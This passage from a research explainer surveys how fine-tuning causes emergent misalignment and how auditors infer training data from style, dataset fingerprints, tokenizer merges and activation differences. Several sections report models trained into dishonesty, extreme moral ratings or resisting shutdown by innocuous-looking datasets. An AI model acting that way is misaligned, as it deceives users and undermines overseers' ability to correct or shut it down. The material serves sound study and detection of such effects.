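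A lower slope does not guarantee less harm, because the lines can also start at different heights. The researchers therefore compared pairs of training runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Updating the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate in 63% of comparisons, but the median difference was only 2 points. The choice of layers mattered more when the models had learned the behaviour well. In pairs where both in-domain rates were at least 50%, updating the last layers gave a lower out-of-domain rate in 94% of comparisons, with a median difference of 28 points.

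Sycophancy rates were roughly equal in and out of domain, whichever layers the researchers updated. But layer depth had a similar effect when they trained a model to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text, so the effect is not confined to harmful personas. Its cause is still unknown.

### Blurred distinctions between personas

The comparison with the mixture formula has so far assumed that fine-tuning changes only the authors' weights. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, first released May 2026) argues that fine-tuning also damages the model's ability to tell the authors apart. If so, the terms p(y | x, a) would change as well.

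Researchers asked four GPT and Qwen models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants. In each role, the models rated 30 statements and questions about morality from 0 to 5, ten times each. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the ratings more extreme. In GPT-4o, the share of ratings at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after fine-tuning on secure code. Ratings also varied more when a model answered the same question repeatedly in the same role. A measure of this consistency fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after fine-tuning on secure code, so most of the drop occurred with either kind of code.

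General incompetence does not easily explain the results. None of the models showed a clear loss on a test of knowledge, and GPT-4o made no mistakes on a simple lookup task with the same response format. The models trained on insecure code also did not just answer like villains. Their ratings for care and fairness stayed high, whereas those of the original models fell when the researchers told them to play toxic characters.

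The evidence from models' internal representations is weaker. In one Qwen model, the representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer effective dimensions after training on insecure code, but the difference from training on secure code was clear only in the final layers. The comparison also used only one training run for each kind of code.

### Foreseeing side effects by reading the data

Fine-tuning data that looks less suspicious than insecure code or dangerous medical advice can also change a model's behaviour on unrelated prompts. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) cite a dataset of business skills that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, a problem discovered after the model's release. They used an automated search to assemble 6,575 small datasets. Many read like normal fine-tuning data, but training on them makes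 a model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or writing as if in the nineteenth century. One dataset contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

To test whether people can foresee such effects, the researchers asked machine learning specialists to read datasets from a sample of 64 and choose the behaviour that each would produce. They analysed 168 predictions by the 21 participants who passed an attention check. Many datasets produced several of the eight behaviours, so the main analysis counted a prediction as correct if it matched any of those. The table compares the participants with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model that read the same datasets.

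| Accepted answers | Chance | Specialists | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour the dataset produced | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the intended behaviour | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

The 86% score overstates how well GPT-5.6 Sol did, because when the model missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading anything, would have scored about 67% and beaten the specialists. The stricter scoring avoids this problem, and the model still did much better than people.

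These figures describe difficult cases, because the search favoured datasets whose effects language models failed to predict. But the participants had a list of eight possible behaviours, an advantage a developer would lack. Without the list, Claude Opus 4.8 made four guesses per dataset, and for 19% of the datasets none matched the intended behaviour.

The effects depend partly on the data and partly on the model. The researchers selected the datasets using a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of them also raised the behaviour in all five other models tested. Among the datasets whose effects no model had predicted correctly in the multiple-choice test, 53% did so. Many of the effects were modest, and some disappeared when the researchers repeated the training, which limits what anyone could predict from the data alone.

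Harmful examples differ in how much misalignment they cause, so sorting examples into harmful and harmless is not enough to predict the effect of fine-tuning on them. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that training on one selected 5% of a harmful dataset produced a misalignment rate of up to 60%, while a different 5% produced only 20%. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a proposal to flag suspicious datasets before fine-tuning without reading them, by measuring how strongly the data activates a model's internal representation of a trait such as malice.

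## Detecting what a model was trained on

Developers rarely publish their training data, so most people who want to know what a model was trained on have to infer it from the model's writing, its internal activity, or its tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. Some tests look for one known kind of text. For example, classifiers can recognise translations, and phrase-completion tests can show that a model has memorised official Chinese wording. Other methods depend less on the auditor guessing in advance what the corpus contains.

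### Biber's features and dimensions

A model's writing is the easiest evidence to collect. In 1988 Douglas Biber described the style of texts by counting 67 grammatical and lexical features, including past-tense verbs, second-person pronouns, hedges such as "almost", and *nominalisations* (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development"). His approach to register also underlies the labels in HPLT 2.0.

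Many of these features rise and fall together. For example, stories tend to have many past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, while legal contracts have few of either (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*). Biber used factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of features that vary together, to reduce the 67 counts to six *dimensions*.

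| Dimension | High scores | Low scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Involved, as in conversation | Informational |
| 2 | Narrative | Non-narrative |
| 3 | Reference that depends on the situation | Explicit reference |
| 4 | Openly persuasive | Neutral |
| 5 | Abstract | Non-abstract |
| 6 | Elaborated on the spot | Integrated |

A text's score on a dimension is a weighted sum of its feature counts:

D = Σ_j w_j · (f_j − μ_j) / σ_j

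Here f_j is the frequency of feature j in the text, μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of that frequency in a reference corpus, and w_j is the feature's weight. Suppose past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns both have weight 1 on the narrative dimension. If a text's frequency of past-tense verbs is one standard deviation above the mean and its frequency of third-person pronouns is two above, these features add 3 points to its score.

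In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) counted 66 such features in the writing of people and six models. They started with 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic articles to podcast transcripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the second passage. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

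GPT-4o used present participial clauses, such as "evading Show's heavy blows", 5.3 times as often as the human writers did, and nominalisations 2.1 times as often. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 had a milder form of the same dense, noun-heavy style, while the base versions used these features at rates close to the human ones. Models with 70 billion parameters wrote in much the same style as those with 8 billion.

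These habits are regular enough to identify a model. A classifier used only the feature counts to predict whether the human author or one of the six models had written a text. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing, and most of its errors confused two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the models' texts as human writing.

Other classifiers, each trained to separate human writing from one model's, were typically 93 to 98% accurate, even on a second corpus with a similar range of genres. They did much worse on scientific abstracts, some of which GPT-3.5 had written. The classifiers trained on base models' output were right only half the time, no better than guessing. Both the genre and the model were new to the classifiers, so it is unclear which caused the failure.

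### Comparing models register by register

A long opening passage already shows the model what style to use. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) instead described a situation, such as a conversation between particular speakers on a given topic, and left the model to work out the register. They tested seven instruction-tuned open models on conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, short stories and BBC news. They compared the mix of Biber's features in human and machine text using maximum mean discrepancy, the measure that Guo and colleagues applied to sentence structure.

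In all five registers, text from each of the seven models differed more from human writing than two samples of human writing differed from each other. Qwen 3 models were closest to human writing in conversation, stories and news, while Apertus, a model with openly documented training data, was closest in academic writing and how-to articles. Conversation was especially hard, and all the models made it too informational.

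Adding up to three human examples to the prompt usually helped only a little. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) similarly reports that ChatGPT's style varies across registers differently from people's, and that prompting reduces some of the differences only marginally.

Register also affects how well a detection method works. In *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content*, Abbas (2025) used a program to compare a human and a machine continuation of the same text and pick the one closer in style to the opening. On samples from Reinhart and colleagues' corpus, the program was right for all 100 podcast transcripts but for only 55 of 100 academic articles. An auditor who validated the program only on speech would greatly overestimate its accuracy on academic articles.

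### Style that comes from tuning

Reinhart and colleagues attribute much of the tuned Llama models' nominalisation-heavy style to instruction tuning, because the base and tuned versions share a pretraining corpus but only the tuned versions have the style to a marked degree. GPT-4o's nominalisations are therefore weak evidence that its corpus was full of academic or bureaucratic prose.

Individual words can mislead in the same way, because a model may overuse them as a result of tuning. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its outputs. These words are unremarkable in fiction, so their overuse could be mistaken for a trace of novels in the corpus. The tuned Llama models also used "camaraderie" more than 20 times as often as people, while the base models' vocabulary was much closer to human usage. Outsiders can't make the same comparison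 for GPT-4o because its base version is not public.

Milička and colleagues had 16 models continue human passages in English and Czech. In English, the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters came closest to human style. Its text differed from the human continuation about as much as the second part of a human text differs from the first. Most of the other models shifted towards informational writing and explicit reference. The tuned models received an instruction that the base models did not need, so the prompt may explain some of the difference between the two groups.

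A prompt alone can change a model's style considerably. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 either a short instruction to continue the text or the long system prompt that OpenAI used in ChatGPT. With the long prompt, its English style was closer to GPT-4's and GPT-4o's than to its own style with the short prompt. The parameters were the same in both cases, so a difference in training could not have caused the change.

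Models from different companies can also share tendencies. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise 86 essays that students had written in 2021. The students' own revisions changed the meaning slightly and in various directions, while the models' revisions changed it much more and all in a similar direction, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits. One company's choice of corpus is unlikely to explain a shift that all three companies' models share, although the companies' web data probably overlaps a great deal. The result also means that text written by a person and then edited by a model is no longer a clean sample of human writing.

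Not all models write in the noun-heavy style. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that older models from the LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral families used more pronouns than human journalists, who preferred nouns and adjectives. The style also doesn't reliably show that a model was trained on machine-written text. Guo and colleagues suspected that such text had made Qwen 1.5's Chinese unnatural. But Qwen 3, which also learned partly from synthetic text and from the outputs of larger models, was among the closest to human English in Nieth and colleagues' tests. So was Apertus, whose developers did not train it on other models' outputs.

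A tuning set is also a corpus, so a style that appears during tuning may still come from a particular kind of text. It might come from the example answers, or from human raters who preferred dense prose. Reinhart and colleagues could not tell which, because developers do not publish enough about tuning. Comparing a base model with its tuned version can therefore show at which stage a style appeared, but not which text caused it.

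### Fingerprints of web datasets

A more specific test also works best on base models. In *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, Mansour and Heckel (2024) trained classifiers to recognise which public dataset a text came from. C4, FineWeb and RefinedWeb all draw their pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and their developers removed duplicates and low-quality pages in similar ways. A classifier with 160 million parameters still identified the right dataset for 74.8% of new texts, compared with 33.3% for guessing. When the choice was only between C4 and FineWeb, it was right about 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers who had studied examples averaged 63%.

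To find out what the classifier had recognised, Mansour and Heckel changed the texts from C4 and FineWeb and trained it again. The table shows its accuracy on each version.

| Version of the texts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 87.4% |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites them sentence by sentence | 83.2% |
| GPT-4o mini rewrites them more freely | 79.5% |
| The same, with line breaks and lists discouraged | 66.0% |
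| Original wording with the formatting removed | 72.4% |
| Word counts only | 63.5% |

Layout, vocabulary and content all help identify a dataset, but none of them explains the whole result. Some clues come from software rather than from the pages' writers. In the DCLM-Baseline dataset, for example, the text-extraction program often put blank lines between sentences. Such a pattern can identify a dataset without revealing anything about its genres, though an auditor who recognises a public dataset can look up what it contains.

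Text generated by a model can be traced to the model's training dataset almost as accurately as text from the dataset itself. Mansour and Heckel took three base models, each trained on a different dataset (RefinedWeb, DCLM-Baseline or FineWeb-Edu), and had each generate 8,192 texts from a single opening token. A classifier trained only on the original datasets matched 89.15% of these texts to the right dataset, compared with 89.76% of texts from the datasets themselves. Because the classifier was not trained on the models' output, it could not have learned quirks of the models that were unrelated to their data. But DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu are unusually easy to recognise, so the method might be less accurate for models trained on C4 and FineWeb.

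The same approach can estimate the proportions of a mixture. A single opening token gives little indication of what kind of text should follow, so each source's weight in the mixture formula should stay close to its share of the corpus. Mansour and Heckel tested this on two models trained on known mixtures of books, code, Wikipedia and other sources. They generated 2,048 texts from each model and counted how many the classifier assigned to each source. The counts roughly matched the true proportions. One model had not been trained on scientific papers or Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and the classifier assigned almost none of its texts to either. The classifier did confuse general Common Crawl text with C4, which is part of the same crawl.

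This result is more encouraging than Roland and So's, in which novels shaped far more of BERT's output than their share of the corpus would suggest. But BERT is not designed to write text from beginning to end.

Classifying individual texts is unreliable when two datasets contain the same sources in different proportions. Suppose dataset X is 70% news and 30% forum posts, and dataset Y is the reverse. The best a classifier can do is assign every news article to X and every forum post to Y, which is right 70% of the time. If the shares were 55% and 45%, it would be right only 55% of the time, even if it could tell news from forum posts perfectly. An auditor with many of a model's outputs can partly avoid this problem by classifying them as news or forum posts and estimating the share of each, but must know which sources to look for and have samples of them.

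Chat models need a different test, because they tend to answer a single token with something like an offer of help. Mansour and Heckel gave seven chat models the same prompts from OpenHermes, a public set of instructions, and trained classifiers to tell their answers apart. Most pairs were easy to separate, but a small classifier could not separate DeepSeek-V3 from GPT-4o, with an error rate of 48.7%, and a much larger one still made errors 30% of the time. The two models' answers to prompts from two other instruction sets were easier to tell apart. They suggest that DeepSeek may have fine-tuned its model on GPT-4o's answers to OpenHermes prompts.

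Fine-tuning a Qwen model on GPT-4o's answers to 30,000 of the prompts lowered the large classifier's accuracy in telling Qwen from GPT-4o from 97.4% to 79.8%. This result makes the explanation plausible, but it does not establish what DeepSeek did.

### Data proportions from a tokenizer

A tokenizer can provide some information about its training text even to people who cannot run the model. Most developers build tokenizers by *byte-pair encoding*. This starts with text split into single bytes (roughly, characters), finds the most frequent pair of neighbours and merges it into a new token. It then recounts the pairs and repeats this tens of thousands of times. The tokenizer stores the merges in order because it has to apply them to new text in the same order. Companies often publish the tokenizers of closed models so that customers can estimate what a request will cost.

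In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the order of a tokenizer's merges to work out the mixture of text it was trained on. Each merge joins the pair of tokens that was most frequent at that step. In GPT-4o's tokenizer, for example, the 52nd merge joins a semicolon to a line break, which indicates that the training text included a substantial amount of computer code.

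An invented example with three pairs illustrates the calculation. The table shows how often each pair occurs in equal-sized samples of English and code.

| Pair | English | Code |
|---|---|---|
| "t" and "h" | 30 | 10 |
| Two spaces | 5 | 40 |
| Semicolon and line break | 0 | 25 |

Let a be the share of code in the tokenizer's training text. The frequency of "th" in the mixture is 30(1 − a) + 10a, or 30 − 20a. The frequency of two spaces is 5 + 35a, and that of a semicolon followed by a line break is 25a. If the first merge joins two spaces, that pair must be at least as frequent as "th". So 5 + 35a ≥ 30 − 20a, and a is at least 45%. If the second merge is "th", that pair must be at least as frequent as the semicolon and line break. So 30 − 20a ≥ 25a, and a is at most 67%. These two merges put the share of code between 45 and 67%, and thousands more would narrow it much further.

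With several categories of text, each merge provides inequalities of the form

Σ_i α_i · c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i · c_i(p) for every other pair p

where α_i is the share of category i, m is the pair merged at that step, and c_i counts how often a pair occurs in a sample of that category after the earlier merges. The auditor's samples are not the original training text, so the inequalities may contradict one another slightly. The method therefore looks for the shares that violate them least in total.

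Hayase and colleagues tested the method on tokenizers they trained on known mixtures of five categories. For mixtures of different languages, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points. For English text from the web, books, Wikipedia, academic papers and code, it was about 1.3 points, compared with about 20 for random guesses. English sources are harder to separate because they share most of their vocabulary. The samples used for the estimate must also resemble the tokenizer's training text. When the researchers used Wikipedia samples to estimate mixtures of ten languages in web text, the typical error rose from about 0.015 to 1.7 points.

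They then applied the method to commercial tokenizers. About 63% of the text behind GPT-3.5's tokenizer appeared to be code, and 39% of the text behind GPT-4o's was in languages other than English. Books made up an estimated 7 to 26% of the text behind each tokenizer, including 15% for GPT-2's, even though OpenAI had collected GPT-2's training text from web pages linked on Reddit.

The estimated shares of books may not match the models' own training data. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the data for the first Llama model, but the estimate for its tokenizer's training data was 23.1%. Hayase and colleagues suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture, perhaps because books have a more standard vocabulary than web pages. Another possible explanation is that the method counted other carefully edited prose as books, because its only English categories apart from code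 were web pages, books, Wikipedia and academic papers.

Developers also reuse tokenizers. OpenAI used the GPT-3.5 tokenizer for GPT-4, and Meta built the Llama 3 tokenizer by adding 27,744 merges to the 100,000 in the GPT-3.5 tokenizer. Most of the merges in Llama 3's tokenizer therefore reflect text that OpenAI chose. Before drawing any conclusion about a model from its tokenizer, an auditor should check whether the tokenizer was new when the model came out.

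### Activation differences after fine-tuning

A tokenizer reveals nothing about later fine-tuning, which usually leaves it unchanged. If an auditor has the model's parameters from before and after fine-tuning, comparing the two can reveal the subject of the fine-tuning data. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They ran both versions of a model on 10,000 random web texts and averaged the difference in internal activity at each of the first five tokens:

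δ_j = average of (h_j after fine-tuning − h_j before)

Here h_j is the list of numbers that represents token j in the model's middle layer. The web texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, so one might expect the average difference to contain little information about that data.

To interpret the difference, the researchers inserted it into a specially designed prompt and recorded which words the model then predicted. They also added an enlarged version of it to the model's activity while the model answered ordinary requests. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the predicted words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, adding the difference made it recommend high-growth stocks instead.

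The method was tested on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents. The others included models trained on harmful advice, models trained to play a word-guessing game, and one that had picked up a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. GPT-5 acted as the investigator and had to describe the purpose of each model's fine-tuning. It received either the results of the activation analysis or only the model's ordinary answers, and in some conditions it could also send its own prompts. Another model graded its descriptions.

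| Evidence available to the investigator | Identified the broad purpose | Identified most details |
|---|---|---|
| Activation analysis, no further prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation analysis and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers and 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

Minder and colleagues think the signal is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can reduce its error by always representing something about baking, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activity that lay along the difference and replaced it with the original model's. The fine-tuned model then predicted its fine-tuning data less well, but in two of the three models tested, predictions of ordinary web text improved.

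More varied training data weakens the signal. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced it substantially. With equal numbers of each, the investigator's average grade fell below the level for identifying even the broad subject. In one Llama model, the one-to-ten mix removed the signal, but the model also learned the false facts less well. Fine-tuning on a broad range of conversations left little or no detectable trace. Most commercial tuning covers many subjects, so the method would probably succeed less than 91% of the time on a commercial model.

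Knowing the subject of the fine-tuning data also does not by itself reveal the data's side effects. The activation analysis alone reliably revealed either the bad data or the abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models trained on harmful advice. An auditor who discovered that a dataset was about business skills would still have to test whether it had made the model dishonest.

The method needs an earlier version of the model for comparison, but not necessarily the one immediately before fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues also compared ten models with versions from before any chat training, and the investigator did about equally well. The method can't reveal the contents of the original pretraining corpus in the same way, because the only earlier model is an untrained network.

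### Tracing an output to documents

None of these methods identifies the documents behind a particular output. In principle, the influence of a document d on an output y is the change in the output's probability when developers leave the document out of the training set D:

I(d) = log p(y | x, D) − log p(y | x, D without d)

Raunak and colleagues made this kind of comparison for individual sentence pairs in a small translation system. Repeating it for each of the billions of documents behind a large model would take far too much computation, so any practical method has to approximate it. Even an exact calculation could be misleading, because if a corpus contains 50 copies of a news article, removing one will change almost nothing, and each copy will appear unimportant even though together they had a large effect. Stance may be even harder to trace, because it can come from thousands of documents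 that each contribute a little.

Searching the corpus for similar wording takes much less computation. Waight and colleagues used this method to find official Chinese text on millions of web pages. A match shows that a text was available to learn from, but a common phrase matches many documents, and a model can learn from a passage without repeating its words. Vetter and colleagues searched by the model's internal features instead of wording, but a document may activate a feature without having created it.

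An auditor who doesn't have the corpus can try *membership inference*, which tests whether a particular text was in the training data. A common test checks whether the model predicts the text unusually well, sometimes by comparison with a second model. Hayase and colleagues cite a survey in which many membership inference tests performed close to chance on models whose developers had removed duplicates from the pretraining data, as developers normally do. If a model can reproduce a long passage word for word, that is much better evidence that the passage was in the training data. But models memorise only a small part of their training data, so failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that it was absent.

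### An order of tests for auditors

An auditor with access only to outputs should first check whether the company has published the tokenizer and whether an earlier model used it. If the tokenizer is new, the auditor can roughly estimate the proportions of languages, code and books from its merge order, which takes at most about a day. The auditor should then test whether the model can complete distinctive phrases from any suspected source. The test should include equally distinctive phrases from other sources, because some models memorise more than others.

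The auditor should examine style and stance later, since many things besides the corpus affect them. The auditor should keep the system prompt fixed, collect outputs in several registers, and compare them with human writing in the same registers and language. The language matters because the models that Milička and colleagues tested departed much further from human style in Czech than in English. The best model in Czech departed about as far as the worst did in English. If a model's answers resemble another chat model's, that is a reason to suspect it was trained on the other model's outputs, especially if the resemblance appears on only one public set of prompts.

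An auditor who has the weights can start by looking for a base version of the same model. The auditor can then generate texts from single tokens and run them through a dataset classifier. Comparing the base and tuned versions will show whether a suspicious style appeared before or after tuning. If the auditor suspects narrow fine-tuning, the natural next test is to compare the two versions' activations. If this test finds nothing, the model may still have been trained on the suspected subject as part of a broader mixture.

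An auditor who has the corpus can use register classifiers to estimate the share of each kind of text, and can search for copied passages to find where other websites repeat a source's wording. Neither method shows that the source changed the model. To test that, the auditor should train small models with and without the source, or continue pretraining copies of an existing model, some on the source and others on text matched for topic, date and length. Training several models for each condition would help separate the source's effect from chance. The tests should include prompts unlike the source, because a change that appears only on similar text may matter little in ordinary use.
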